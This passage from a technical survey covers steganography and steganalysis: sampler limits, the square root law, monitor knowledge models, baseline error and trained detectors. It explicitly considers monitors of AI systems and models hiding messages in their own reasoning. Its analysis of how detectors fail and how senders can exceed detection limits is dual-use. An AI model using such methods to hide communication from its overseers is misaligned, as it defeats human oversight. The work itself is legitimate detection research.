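Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich also construct a channel in which a sampler with a memory of $\alpha-1$ messages is useless, although a memory of $\alpha$ would be enough. Each message is a random number with a digital signature on that number and the $\alpha$ numbers before it. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

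A sampler whose memory is one message too short lacks one of the numbers that the signature should cover, so it returns a signature on a random number instead, which fails the check. The signatures on the messages in between might otherwise reveal the missing number, so the construction first combines the numbers into a single value that hides it.

The sender may also have a stock of complete covertexts, but she can only resend them. If she has a thousand, the monitor asks for 1,001 texts of the same length and raises an alarm at any duplicate or invalid signature. The monitor's advantage is then within a negligible amount of 1, assuming discrete logarithms are hard to compute (Theorem 4).

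This monitor needs little computing power beyond what it takes to generate the texts, because signatures are quick to check. But it has to know to check the signatures. A monitor that looked only at the random numbers would find nothing wrong, however long it ran.

### Language models as samplers

In 2006, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich knew of no natural channel that anyone could sample after a given history. They noted that the output of a randomized program could be sampled perfectly, but that sending it would tend to arouse suspicion. Language models have changed this, because their text is the output of a randomized program and is now common.

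*Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) divides the error of a sender who uses a language model into two parts. If $C$ is the true channel, $M$ the model's distribution and $S$ the stegotext distribution, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(C,S)\le\mathrm{TV}(C,M)+\mathrm{TV}(M,S).$$

A better way of encoding the hidden message shrinks only $\mathrm{TV}(M,S)$. If the model is imitating a human writer, its errors in imitating that writer remain, and $\mathrm{TV}(C,M)$ is unchanged. But if the ordinary messages come from the same model with the same settings, $\mathrm{TV}(C,M)$ is zero. A program that can call the model repeatedly on the same history then has the perfect sampler that the proofs assume. A model hiding messages within its own reasoning may not be able to sample repeatedly from the same history.

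The same paper states that any monitor needs at least on the order of $1/\delta^2$ samples to notice a total variation distance of $\delta$. That is right for a slight shift in the frequency of common words, but not in general. Suppose one message in a hundred contains a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, so that $\delta=0.01$. A monitor that knows the phrase has a 95% chance of finding it within 300 messages, far fewer than the 10,000 given by the formula. In general, a monitor's advantage from $n$ independent messages can't exceed $n\delta$.

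### A sender who draws too few samples

A monitor may detect a sender who has an accurate sampler but draws too few messages from it. Hopper and colleagues consider a sender who draws at most $s$ ordinary messages to hide $\log_2 s+c$ bits, and who has no other knowledge of the channel. Their Theorem 5 shows that, on some channel, a monitor can detect this sender with an advantage of nearly $1-2^{-c}$.

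With $s=1{,}024$ and 20 hidden bits, $c=10$. There are $2^{20}$ possible hidden messages, and under a given key each ordinary message decodes to one of them. The sender's 1,024 draws therefore cover at most 1,024 hidden messages, and the chance that they include the one she wants to send is at most 1/1,024. If none of her draws decodes to it, she has to send an ordinary message she has never seen.

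In the channel that Hopper and colleagues construct, the sender can't invent an ordinary message. Each one is a pair $(x,y)$, where $x$ is random and $y=p(x)$ for a secret polynomial $p$ of degree $s+1$ with random coefficients. Suppose $s=1{,}024$ and the arithmetic is in a finite field with 128-bit elements. Then $p$ has 1,026 coefficients, so the sender's 1,024 pairs don't determine it, and they give her no information about $p(x)$ at a new $x$. A guess is right with probability $2^{-128}$.

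The monitor draws 1,026 pairs with different values of $x$ and solves for $p$. (The paper asks for only $s+1$ pairs, one too few for a polynomial of this degree, but that doesn't affect the argument.) It then asks the sender to hide a random 20-bit message, and raises an alarm if the resulting pair is not on the curve. Covertext never causes an alarm. The monitor's advantage is therefore at least

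$$1-2^{-10}-2^{-128}-(\text{probability of a decoding error}),$$

or about 99.9% if the receiver always decodes correctly.

With 1,025 pairs, even a monitor with unlimited computing power learns nothing about whether a new pair is genuine. For any new $x$ and any value of $y$, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1,025 passes through all 1,025 known points and $(x,y)$. Every coefficient was random, so all these polynomials, and therefore all values of $y$, are equally likely. If the sender's invented pair is otherwise random, it looks just like a real one. One more sample raises the monitor's advantage from zero to 99.9%.

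Any 1,027 ordinary pairs that follow the same history lie on one curve of degree 1,025. A monitor that knows this rule can also test the suspect's own pairs against it, without any pairs it knows to be genuine.

This channel is artificial, and its polynomial depends on the sender's sampling limit. A sender who knew the rule and drew two more pairs could work out $p$ and generate as many messages as she liked. Theorem 5 therefore shows that no universal scheme (one that works on every channel with enough min-entropy) can use so few samples. It doesn't show that email or human conversation is as hard to imitate as this channel.

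### The price of each extra bit

A sender can hide more bits in each message by drawing more times from the channel. Hopper and colleagues give a scheme that keeps drawing until a message decodes to the right $\lambda$ bits, which takes about $2^\lambda$ draws. The one-bit scheme had to stop at two draws because the coin for a repeated message stayed the same. The new scheme counts how often each message has come up and tosses a new coin each time. With a truly random function, its output has exactly the channel's distribution. The receiver doesn't know the counts, so it assumes that each message came up for the first time, which is usually true if the channel has enough min-entropy.

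Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, prove that no sender can do much better if all she can do is sample the channel and all she knows about it is its min-entropy. If she hides $w$ bits per message, then on some channel the average number of draws per message is at least

$$\frac{2^w}{e}\left(\frac12-\rho-R\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of a decoding failure and $\varepsilon$ is the insecurity. If $H$ of the $S$ possible messages are ordinary, $R$ is $S/(S-H)$. This version gives the monitor a way to check whether any given message is ordinary. When $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ are close to zero, the numbers are:

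| Hidden bits per message | Minimum average draws | Draws in a matching scheme |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 188 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 193,000 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 198 million | 1.07 billion |

At one draw per second, hiding 20 bits in one message would take more than two days. Spreading them over twenty messages would take about forty draws, or forty seconds. Under the bound, a sender therefore needs many draws to hide a lot in each message, but few to leak information slowly.

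The proof has two parts. A sender who sends only messages she has drawn can form few combinations from few draws, so she can't encode most hidden messages. A sender who makes up a message has to guess whether it is ordinary. In the channels that Dedić and colleagues use, the ordinary messages are a random subset of all possible messages, so a made-up message is ordinary with probability at most $H/S$. If half of all possible messages are ordinary, the monitor catches at least half of the made-up ones.

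An efficient monitor can't store a list of every ordinary message if there are too many. Dedić and colleagues therefore replace the random subset with a pseudorandom one and give the monitor the short seed that generates it. The monitor can then check any message quickly, while to the sender, who lacks the seed, the subset looks random. Their definition of insecurity limits the length of the monitor's description as well as its time and queries, so prior knowledge of the channel is treated as a resource.

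The bound also depends on how secure the scheme is. With $R=2$ and perfect decoding, the bound disappears once the insecurity reaches 1/4, so a sender willing to accept that much risk might need fewer draws. Dedić and colleagues also note that senders who use more knowledge of the channel can be much more efficient. A program with access to a language model's next-word probabilities is such a sender, so the table doesn't apply to it.

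However, sampling can't overcome a shortage of min-entropy. If the woman's independent replies are taken three at a time, the most likely block is "yes, yes, yes", with a probability of 27/64, or about 42%. A sender who tries to hide two bits in each block has four possible messages, and if decoding is reliable, this block can stand for only one of them under a given key. Averaged over the four messages, the block therefore appears at most 25% of the time, so for at least one message it appears at most that often. A monitor that chooses this message to be hidden and raises an alarm at any block except "yes, yes, yes" has an advantage of at least 0.17 from one block. Theorem 6 of Hopper and colleagues shows that repeating the test turns such gaps into near-certain detection.

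### The square root law

Many senders change small parts of an ordinary photograph or text instead of generating a whole message, and they don't know its exact distribution. In 1996, Ross Anderson suspected that such senders would have to hide proportionally less as they sent more, because a warden with more covertext can estimate its statistics better. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) proves this for independent bits, so the proof applies directly to the yes-or-sure channel.

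Suppose the woman's replies are independent and the sender leaves most of them unchanged. The key selects a fraction $\beta$ of the replies, in which she says "yes" for a hidden 0 and "sure" for a hidden 1. The frequency of "sure" rises from 1/4 to $1/4+\beta/4$. Over $n$ replies, this adds about $n\beta/4$ "sure"s, while the count's standard deviation is about $0.43\sqrt n$. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the excess becomes detectable as $n$ grows. To stay hidden, the sender has to reduce $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of hidden bits, $m=\beta n$, can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

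Filler's formula for the relative entropy has the leading term

$$D\approx\frac{n\beta^2(p-q)^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the ordinary frequency of "sure" and $q$ is its frequency among the replaced replies. With $p=1/4$ and $q=1/2$, this becomes $m^2/(6n)$. If the sender wants $D$ to be at most 0.01, she can hide about $0.245\sqrt n$ bits, and the monitor's best advantage is then about 0.06. The table compares this with a sender who always replaces 1% of her replies.

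| Replies | Hidden bits at $D=0.01$ | Hidden bits at a fixed 1% | Monitor's advantage at a fixed 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 24 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 245 | 10,000 | over 0.99 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,449 | 1,000,000 | almost 1 |

A hundred times as much traffic allows only ten times as many hidden bits, whereas with a perfect sampler the payload grows in proportion to traffic. For example, the one-bit scheme uses 150 replies per hidden bit, so it hides about 67 bits in 10,000 replies and 6,700 in a million.

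When replies are independent, no test does better than counting "sure"s, so extra computing power doesn't help the monitor. A longer record helps it a great deal.

Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extend the proof to channels in which neighbouring parts depend on each other. The version in Filler's dissertation makes three assumptions:

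- The sender changes each part of the covertext independently, with fixed probabilities.
- Each part of the covertext depends only on the part before it, by a rule that stays the same throughout, and any value can follow any other.
- The scheme is not perfectly secure.

The monitor in this proof counts how often a particular pair of values occurs side by side. Filler assumes that the monitor knows the channel completely but adds that this isn't essential, since the law applies whenever the monitor can build a detector that works at all.

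If some values can never follow others, the sender may be much worse off. Suppose she uses the same method on the woman who never says "sure" twice in a row, and keeps the replaced replies far apart. Each hidden bit has about a one-in-five chance of producing "sure, sure". After ten hidden bits, the chance that this has happened at least once is about 90%, no matter how many ordinary replies surround them, so her safe payload doesn't grow with traffic.

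The sender gains a little by letting the hidden message determine which replies she changes, because the positions then carry information too. In a million replies, flipping 122 words shifts the frequency of "sure" as much as replacing 245 does, and the choice of positions can carry up to about 1,750 bits. This adds a logarithmic factor to the law, so a hundred times as much traffic allows about twelve times the payload instead of ten.

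Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, adapted earlier results about batches of images to a single image and tested the law on real hiding methods. Filler reproduces measurements for F5, which hides data by changing the numbers that encode a JPEG image. For each image size, the researchers looked for the largest payload that kept a trained detector's error rate at a fixed level. This payload grew as the 0.532 power of image size at a 10% error rate and as the 0.535 power at 25%, both close to a square root.

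### Senders who escape the law

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the law because its proofs restrict which hiding methods the sender may use. In other models, payload can grow in proportion to traffic, and the paper attributes the disagreement to different views of which methods are realistic. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) reports that a sender can exceed the law's limit with a model of covertext estimated from examples.

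A sender may not even need to know how often each ordinary message occurs. The original yes-or-sure woman chooses each reply independently, so "yes, sure" and "sure, yes" are equally likely. A sender can take her ordinary replies two at a time and, whenever the two differ, put them in the order that encodes the next encrypted bit. If the encrypted bits are truly random, this changes no probabilities. Three pairs in eight differ, so a million replies hide about 187,500 bits with perfect security. The sender does need to know that the replies are independent. With the woman who never repeats "sure", reordering the pairs would sometimes put two "sure" replies side by side.

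*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) treats a more general case, in which the sender doesn't know the channel's probabilities but can sample from it and knows a limit on how far back its memory goes. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey, states that perfect security requires the sender to know the distribution of covertext, a claim that is too strong for channels like the yes-or-sure one. It adds, more plausibly, that nobody knows the exact statistics of digital media and that all practical schemes there are imperfect. A sender is unlikely to know the memory limit for a photograph either.

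Senders can also do better than the square root by choosing where to hide data. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies a sender who spreads a payload over many images, using a trained detector to find those where hidden data changes the detector's output least. Earlier work found that when the monitor uses the same detector, the safe payload grew as about the 0.85 power of the number of images, in tests of up to 16,000. At that rate, a hundred times as many images allow about fifty times the payload. The researchers attribute this to a noticeable share of images that hardly affect the detector's output even when full of hidden data.

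If the monitor uses a different detector, the exponent generally falls, and so does the payload for any given number of images. This happens whether the monitor's detector is better or worse than the sender's, because some images that the sender's detector rates as safe produce a clear response in the monitor's.

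## Proofs for monitors that do not know what ordinary messages look like

In most of the theorems so far, the monitor knows the channel perfectly, while the sender can only draw samples from it. Dedić and colleagues proved that such a sender needs exponentially many samples to hide many bits in each message. In *Security Levels in Steganography*, Liśkiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel (2015) object that this model favors the monitor too heavily. By its standard, every scheme that people use in practice, including F5, is insecure, which doesn't help someone who has to find the hidden data.

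A scheme counts as insecure if some monitor can detect it on some channel, even one that no sender would ever use. In effect, the monitor can pick the channel and then prepare for it.

### Who picks the channel

Liśkiewicz and colleagues start from a family of channels, such as JPEG photographs from many different cameras. Write $\mathrm{Adv}_C(W)$ for the advantage of monitor $W$ on channel $C$. The monitors all have the same limits on time, queries and length of hidden message, and each can draw ordinary messages from the real channel for comparison. There are then four ways to turn the advantages into a single number:

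| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Insecurity | $\max_W \max_C \mathrm{Adv}_C(W)$ |
| Universal detectability | $\max_W \min_C \mathrm{Adv}_C(W)$ |
| Specific detectability | $\min_C \max_W \mathrm{Adv}_C(W)$ |
| Detectability on average | $\max_W \mathbb{E}_C\,\mathrm{Adv}_C(W)$ |

Insecurity measures how well the best monitor does on the channel that suits it best. Universal detectability measures how well a single monitor is guaranteed to do on every channel in the family, without knowing which one it will face. For specific detectability, the sender gets the channel most favourable to it, but the monitor can be built for that channel. For detectability on average, the channel is drawn at random and the monitor isn't told which one it is, so the measure is how well a single monitor can do on average across the family.

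Suppose nine women in ten reply "sure" a quarter of the time and "yes" otherwise, while the tenth replies "sure" three quarters of the time. A careless sender uses each word half the time, whichever woman she is imitating. A monitor sees one reply and has no other sample. If it raises an alarm at "sure", its advantage is 1/4 against the common kind of woman and −1/4 against the rare kind. An alarm at "yes" reverses these figures. The insecurity and the specific detectability are therefore both 1/4. The average advantage of the alarm at "sure" is $0.9\times\frac14-0.1\times\frac14=0.2$. Universal detectability is zero, because any advantage a monitor has against one kind of woman comes with an equal disadvantage against the other, so it can do no better than ignore the reply.

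If the monitor first hears forty ordinary replies from the same woman, it will misjudge which kind she is less than once in a thousand times, and all four measures come out at about 1/4. The measures differed before because the monitor did not know the channel, and in this example forty replies are enough for it to learn.

Universal detectability can never exceed specific or average detectability, and neither of those can exceed insecurity. Liśkiewicz and colleagues choose average detectability as the sensible measure. A scheme that is secure on one channel and completely insecure on all the others has zero universal and specific detectability, because both measures take the minimum over channels.

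The average has weaknesses too. It depends on how likely each channel is, which someone has to decide. The average can also be 0.01 when detection is guaranteed on one channel in a hundred, so a low average doesn't protect a sender who always uses that channel.

Averaging over a family of channels is also different from mixing them into one channel. Suppose each channel allows only a small set of strings, but together the sets cover all strings evenly. Hiding is trivial in the mixture because every string is equally likely, but most strings would never appear on any single channel.

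### A sender who imitates the wrong channel

Liśkiewicz and colleagues then build a stegosystem whose sender doesn't try to learn the real channel. She and the receiver share a key for a pseudorandom permutation $P$ (a scrambling of $n$-bit strings that looks random to anyone without the key) and a random seed $\omega$, which selects a channel $C_\omega$ from the family. They know $C_\omega$ is almost certainly the wrong channel. Since she never samples the real one, the limits on sampling don't affect her.

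To hide an $n$-bit message $M$, the sender draws a random $n$-bit string $T_0$ and computes $T_1=P(T_0\oplus M)$, where $T_0\oplus M$ is $M$ with its bits flipped wherever $T_0$ has a 1. She cuts both strings into blocks of $b$ bits and sends one message per block. With 32-bit blocks, a 128-bit secret takes eight messages, and the first four carry only the random string.

The sender picks the message for each block by interval encoding, which lays all the messages of $C_\omega$ along a line of length one, gives each a stretch equal to its probability, and cuts the line into $2^b$ equal pieces. To send a block with value $\rho$, the sender picks a random point in piece number $\rho$ and sends the message whose stretch covers it. If the blocks look random, so do the points, and each message turns up with exactly the probability it has in $C_\omega$. The receiver works out the piece number from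 the message. A stretch that straddles a cut can cause an error, but if the channel has $h$ bits of min-entropy, this happens with probability at most $2^{-(h-b)}$ per block.

How well can a monitor do against this sender? Theorem 2 answers with a second game, in which a player draws messages from a channel $C$ and then receives more messages, either from $C$ again or from another channel picked at random from the family. The player has to say whether the source has changed. Let $\mathrm{Dist}$ be the best advantage in this game. Then

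$$\mathrm{Dist}(t,q,l)-\epsilon\;\le\;\mathrm{AvgDetect}(t,q,l)\;\le\;\mathrm{Dist}(p(t),q,l)+\epsilon,$$

$$\epsilon=2\,\mathrm{InSec}_P(p(t),\,l/n)+\left(\frac{l^2}{n^2}-\frac{l}{n}\right)2^{-n},$$

where $p$ is a fixed polynomial, the channels are equally likely and $l$ is the total number of hidden bits. If the monitor asks for a million ($2^{20}$) hidden messages of 128 bits each, the last term is about $2^{-88}$. The average detectability of the scheme is therefore almost exactly the difficulty of telling two channels of the family apart.

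The proof first replaces $T_0$ and $T_1$ with truly random bits, a change no efficient monitor will detect if the permutation is good. The sender's text then has the same distribution as ordinary messages in $C_\omega$, a channel chosen without regard to the real one. The monitor can now succeed only by detecting that the text comes from a different channel, which is the second game. Conversely, anyone who is good at the second game can serve as a monitor.

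Whether the sender can avoid detection then depends on the family. If the family consists of two equally common kinds of women, and each message is a block of replies, the sender imitates the wrong kind half the time. When she does, a few dozen replies are enough to detect her, so her average detectability is about one half. She needs a family whose members are hard to tell apart even for someone who can sample them.

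### The same scheme with and without the seed

The channels that Dedić and colleagues use to prove their lower bound form such a family. At each point in the conversation, $2^h$ of the possible $\sigma$-bit strings are ordinary, all equally likely, and only someone with the channel's $\eta$-bit seed can tell which ones they are.

If $h=64$ and $\sigma=\eta=128$, one string in $2^{64}$ is ordinary, so the messages are like voucher codes. A guard who has seen a million valid codes still can't tell whether the next one is genuine, although the till can check it.

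For this family, Theorem 4 bounds the average detectability by

$$3\,\mathrm{InSec}_F+2\,\mathrm{InSec}_P+\left(\frac{l^2}{n^2}-\frac{l}{n}\right)2^{-n}+9q^2\,2^{-(h+1)}+3t\,2^{-\eta},$$

where $F$ is the pseudorandom function that generates the sets. With $n=128$, $q=2^{20}$ texts and $t=2^{60}$ steps, the fourth term is $9\times2^{-25}$, or about $2.7\times10^{-7}$. The third is $2^{-88}$ and the fifth about $10^{-20}$. So unless someone can break $F$ or $P$, the monitor's average advantage is below three in ten million.

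Theorem 5 concerns the same sender and gives the monitor the seed of the real channel. For every channel in the family, some efficient monitor has an advantage of at least

$$1-\mathrm{InSec}_F-t\,2^{-\eta}-2^{(h-\sigma)q\ell}-(q\ell)^2\,2^{-h},$$

where $\ell=n/b$ is the number of blocks in the random string $T_0$. With one text and 32-bit blocks, $\ell$ is 4. The last two terms are $2^{-256}$ and $2^{-60}$, and $t\,2^{-\eta}$ is only $2^{-68}$ even with $2^{60}$ steps. The monitor asks the sender to hide anything at all, checks the first four messages against the seed and raises an alarm if any of them is not ordinary. Covertext never sets it off.

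| | Monitor that can sample the channel | Monitor that has the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect texts | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Advantage | at most $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | at least $1-10^{-18}$ |

Both figures leave out the insecurity of $F$ and $P$. The only difference between the monitors is that one knows sixteen bytes that the other doesn't, and the other can't make up for this with a million texts and $2^{60}$ steps.

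Sampling helps so little because the strings in a random set share no pattern. As long as neither sample contains a repeat, $q$ draws from a random set of $2^h$ strings have exactly the same distribution as $q$ draws from all strings. Until a string repeats, the sample therefore contains no information about which other strings are ordinary. For a million draws from a set of $2^{64}$ strings, the chance of a repeat is below $2^{-24}$.

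The bound weakens as $q$ grows. It is 0.28 at $2^{30}$ texts and exceeds 1 at $2^{31}$, which makes it useless. The definition limits only the suspect's texts, but the proof also counts the monitor's own samples against $q$. A simple attack works soon after that point. The monitor collects $2^{33}$ ordinary opening messages and $2^{33}$ from the suspect, and raises an alarm if the two lists have no string in common. An innocent suspect's list will match in about four places, so the probability of a false alarm is $e^{-4}$, under 2%. The sender's list will almost never match. Each list takes about 137 gigabytes, so a single server could run the comparison, but with a thousandth as many messages, no amount of processing would make the attack work.

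A monitor with unlimited time can identify the seed from three ordinary messages. A wrong seed has a $2^{-64}$ chance of making any given string ordinary, so among $2^{128}$ seeds the expected number of wrong ones that fit all three messages is $2^{128}\times2^{-192}=2^{-64}$. The monitor tries every seed, finds the right one and so has the knowledge that Theorem 5 requires. An efficient monitor with the same three messages has enough information to determine the seed but can't compute it. Ignorance of the channel therefore amounts to a lack of computing power here, provided that the channel has a short description.

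Liśkiewicz and colleagues also consider a lazier sender, whose software always uses one built-in, publicly known seed. The monitor raises an alarm if the suspect's messages all fall in the set that this seed generates. Ordinary messages from a random channel almost never do, so the scheme's average detectability is close to 1. But its specific detectability is close to zero, because one channel in the family matches the built-in seed. The careful sender's scheme has average detectability close to zero and specific detectability close to 1, and this reversal is why Liśkiewicz and colleagues reject specific detectability. The lazy sender's monitor doesn't need to know anything about ordinary messages, because it knows what stegotext looks like.

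### From artificial channels to real ones

The channels of Theorem 4 are extremely unlike language, because a thousand random strings give no information about the next one, while someone who has read a thousand English sentences can judge a new one. Theorem 2 also covers natural channels if the sender can compute their probabilities, but for those channels it may well favour the monitor. If readers can tell two writers apart from samples, they can just as reliably detect a sender who imitates the wrong writer.

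The proofs also let the monitor sample the real channel at any time. A monitor of an AI system may not be able to do this, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain a clean reference sample of model reasoning. The theorem therefore gives the monitor too little to learn from in one respect and perhaps too much access in another, so the figure of three in ten million shouldn't be treated as an upper or lower bound for real text.

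The claims have become more modest since 2015. The original abstract describes schemes that are insecure by the standard definition but "cannot be detected by the adversary in practice". In the 2017 journal version, Liśkiewicz and colleagues write instead that it is unclear how anyone could successfully attack these schemes.

Berndt (2017), in *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, counts their definition of security among the more realistic ones, but he also weakens one of the arguments for it. Dedić and colleagues had shown that every efficient high-rate scheme fails on at least one channel in a family, which leaves open that each scheme fails on a different channel. Under cryptographic assumptions, Berndt constructs a single channel on which every efficient scheme is insecure or unreliable if the number of bits it hides per message grows faster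 than a logarithm. The complaint about the monitor's knowledge still applies, because "insecure" still means that a monitor built for that channel would succeed.

Berndt also extends the positive results to somewhat more realistic messages. An earlier scheme by Liśkiewicz and colleagues gives the sender partial knowledge of the channel, but works only on very simple channels. Berndt's version handles channels described by patterns, which are roughly templates with blanks to fill in, and he says its transmission rate matches that of practical systems.

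The average measure has not replaced the standard ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still presents two definitions of security, one based on Cachin's relative entropy and one that considers polynomial-time adversaries.

Barbier and Alt (2008) had already tried to define a more realistic monitor in *Practical Insecurity for Effective Steganalysis*. They objected that provably secure schemes had too many constraints for real use, and that people were breaking practical schemes without any link to the formal models. They defined two adversaries, one representing a detector built against a particular scheme and the other a general-purpose detector. A scheme that is insecure against either is also insecure in the classical models, so a working detector puts a lower bound on insecurity. But a scheme that is secure against both may still be detected by a monitor that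 knows more.

Beneš and Böhme (2024), in *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, sort monitors by what they know about the sender's choices. A "realistic" monitor, as the literature uses the term, lacks knowledge of one or more of the covertext source, the hiding method, and the message. A better-informed monitor can draw covertexts from the sender's source, or run the hiding method on covertexts and keys of its choice. Cachin's definition assumes a monitor that can do both and also knows the message.

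A monitor that has the original covertext, such as the untouched photograph, is stronger still. If the sender hides data in the last bits of pixels, this monitor fails only when every hidden bit happens to match the bit already there. For a 20-bit message, that happens about one time in a million. Generated text has no original to compare against, so Beneš and Böhme point out that the monitor must instead tell which of two sources of pseudorandomness produced the text.

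### What a wrong baseline costs

Real monitors usually have a slightly inaccurate estimate of the channel, rather than exact knowledge or none at all, and the damage caused by the error is easy to calculate.

Suppose a monitor scores each message, perhaps by how improbable a small language model finds it, and averages the scores. Measure scores in units of their standard deviation, and let hidden content raise the mean score by $\delta=0.01$. The average of $n$ independent messages has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. If the monitor knows the ordinary mean, it puts its threshold halfway, 0.005 above it. For both error rates to be 5%, this distance has to equal 1.645 standard deviations of the average:

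$$\frac{\delta}{2}\sqrt n=1.645,\qquad n=\left(\frac{3.29}{0.01}\right)^2\approx108{,}000.$$

That is a lot of text, but a busy AI system might produce it in a day.

If the monitor's estimate of the ordinary mean is 0.02 too high, its threshold is 0.025 above the true mean, while the stegotext average settles only 0.01 above it. As messages accumulate, the averages for both kinds of text end up below the threshold and the alarm never sounds. If the estimate is 0.02 too low, both averages end up above the threshold and the alarm always sounds.

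| Messages | Advantage, correct baseline | Advantage, baseline 0.02 too high |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 108,000 | 0.90 | under 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | over 0.999999 | almost 0 |

The biased monitor performs best after about 2,500 messages, when random variation still pushes some stegotext over the threshold, and then performs worse as it sees more.

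If the baseline error is less than half the shift, or 0.005, the threshold stays between the two means and enough messages will eventually separate them, but the number needed rises steeply as the error grows. An error of 0.004 leaves the threshold only 0.001 from one of the means, and the monitor then needs 2.7 million messages, 25 times as many as before, for a 5% error rate on that side. Above 0.005, no number of messages is enough. Choosing a different threshold doesn't help if the monitor knows only that its error may be that large, because the same average could come from an innocent writer with a slightly higher mean or a sender with a slightly lower one.

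Radio engineers call this limit the "SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall". *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) shows that a detector whose model of the noise is slightly wrong cannot reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long it listens. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the idea to brain recordings and gives the wall as $\rho-1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the noise power is uncertain. If the noise power is known to within 1% either way, the wall is at about 0.02, which is twice the uncertainty, as in the calculation above.

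Random error in the monitor's view of the channel hurts detection much less than an unknown baseline does. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a radio monitor that subtracts its best estimate of the public signal and tests what is left. The subtraction error adds to the noise in the monitor's receiver. If the error is as strong as the noise, the sender can hide twice as much, but her payload still grows only as the square root of the traffic. This holds if the monitor knows the combined strength of noise and error. The paper excludes a fixed uncertainty about that strength and cites earlier work in which such uncertainty lets the sender hide data at a constant rate.

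The yes-or-sure channel shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the monitor knows only that an innocent woman says "sure" between 24% and 26% of the time, and the sender's true rate is 25%. If she replaces 4% of her replies at random with encrypted bits, her rate rises to 26%, and her text has the same distribution as that of an innocent woman at the top of the range. In a million replies she hides 40,000 bits, compared with 245 under the square root law with $D=0.01$, and in a hundred million she hides four million.

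The 40,000-bit figure depends on how one models the monitor's ignorance, though, because it assumes that the monitor's uncertainty never shrinks. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, finds a parallel to the square root law when the detector has imperfect information about the source of covertexts.

A monitor can shrink the error in its baseline by collecting messages that it knows to be clean. With $m$ clean messages from the right channel, the baseline's random error is about $1/\sqrt m$. To reach 5% error rates, the monitor then needs about 216,000 clean messages and as many from the suspect. If it has only 10,000 clean messages, its advantage can't rise above about 0.38 on average, even with unlimited text from the suspect. Clean messages from the wrong source, such as another model or another subject, add an error that doesn't shrink as $m$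 grows, and experiments with trained detectors have measured how much such mismatches hurt detection.

A monitor can catch the sender who says every word twice without knowing how often ordinary messages use "yes" and "sure", even though she keeps both words at their usual frequencies. It counts how often each word occurs in the suspect's text, calculates how often neighbouring replies would match if they were independent, and compares this with how often they do match. If she says "yes" three-quarters of the time and "sure" otherwise, independent neighbours would match 5/8 of the time. Hers match 13/16 of the time, because half of the neighbouring pairs are one word said twice and the other half match at the ordinary rate. The monitor still has to know that ordinary replies are independent, but it does not have to measure the channel to within half a percent of a standard deviation.

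## Experiments with trained statistical detectors

A monitor can learn from examples which statistics to use when no one has specified them in advance. Researchers generate a few thousand covertexts and stegotexts, label them, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then test the classifier on texts held back from training. If half of those texts are stegotexts, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 55% accuracy is an advantage of 0.1.

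Papers that prove a text scheme secure against every efficient monitor often also test it against trained detectors. These detectors are given covertexts sampled from the sender's own language model with the same settings, which is close to an ideal baseline. But the detectors are usually far smaller than that model and do little computation.

### Scores near 50%

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, generated 5,000 pairs of texts from each of three sender models. Each pair consisted of a covertext and a stegotext with the same number of tokens, so length gave nothing away. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Their detectors were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models designed to analyse text rather than write it. Against the paper's own scheme, the detectors had these accuracies:

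| Detector | Parameters | GPT-2 as sender | OPT-1.3B as sender | Llama-2-7B as sender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 49.3% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 51.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 48.9% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

Against an earlier scheme called SparSamp, detector accuracies ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%. The eighteen results average 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points around 50%. The paper's description fits a test set of either 1,000 or 2,000 texts, for which guessing would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 or 1.1 points respectively, so there is no sign that any detector learned anything.

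In the paper's main experiments, each text hides 128 bits, which takes about 22 tokens on GPT-2 and 36 on Llama-2-7B. If the detection test used the same message length, each text given to the detectors was only a sentence or two long.

Yan and Murawaki also asked three people to classify 250 covertexts and 250 stegotexts from each model. The three were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time. Yan and Murawaki remark that statistical classifiers already outperform humans at this task, but in their own tests both performed at about chance.

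Two papers by Pang and Bai used longer texts but fewer of them. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) tested six schemes on Chinese social media posts and answers to English questions, each up to 500 tokens long. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) tested eight schemes on texts of up to 800 tokens. In both papers, the senders were models with about 7 billion parameters, and the detector was TS-CSW, a classifier built on BERT. Each test used 1,000 covertexts and 1,000 stegotexts, with 1,200 of these texts for training and 400 for the final score. The detector scored between 49.7% and 55.2% in the 2025 paper and between 50.1% and 55.3% in the 2026 paper.

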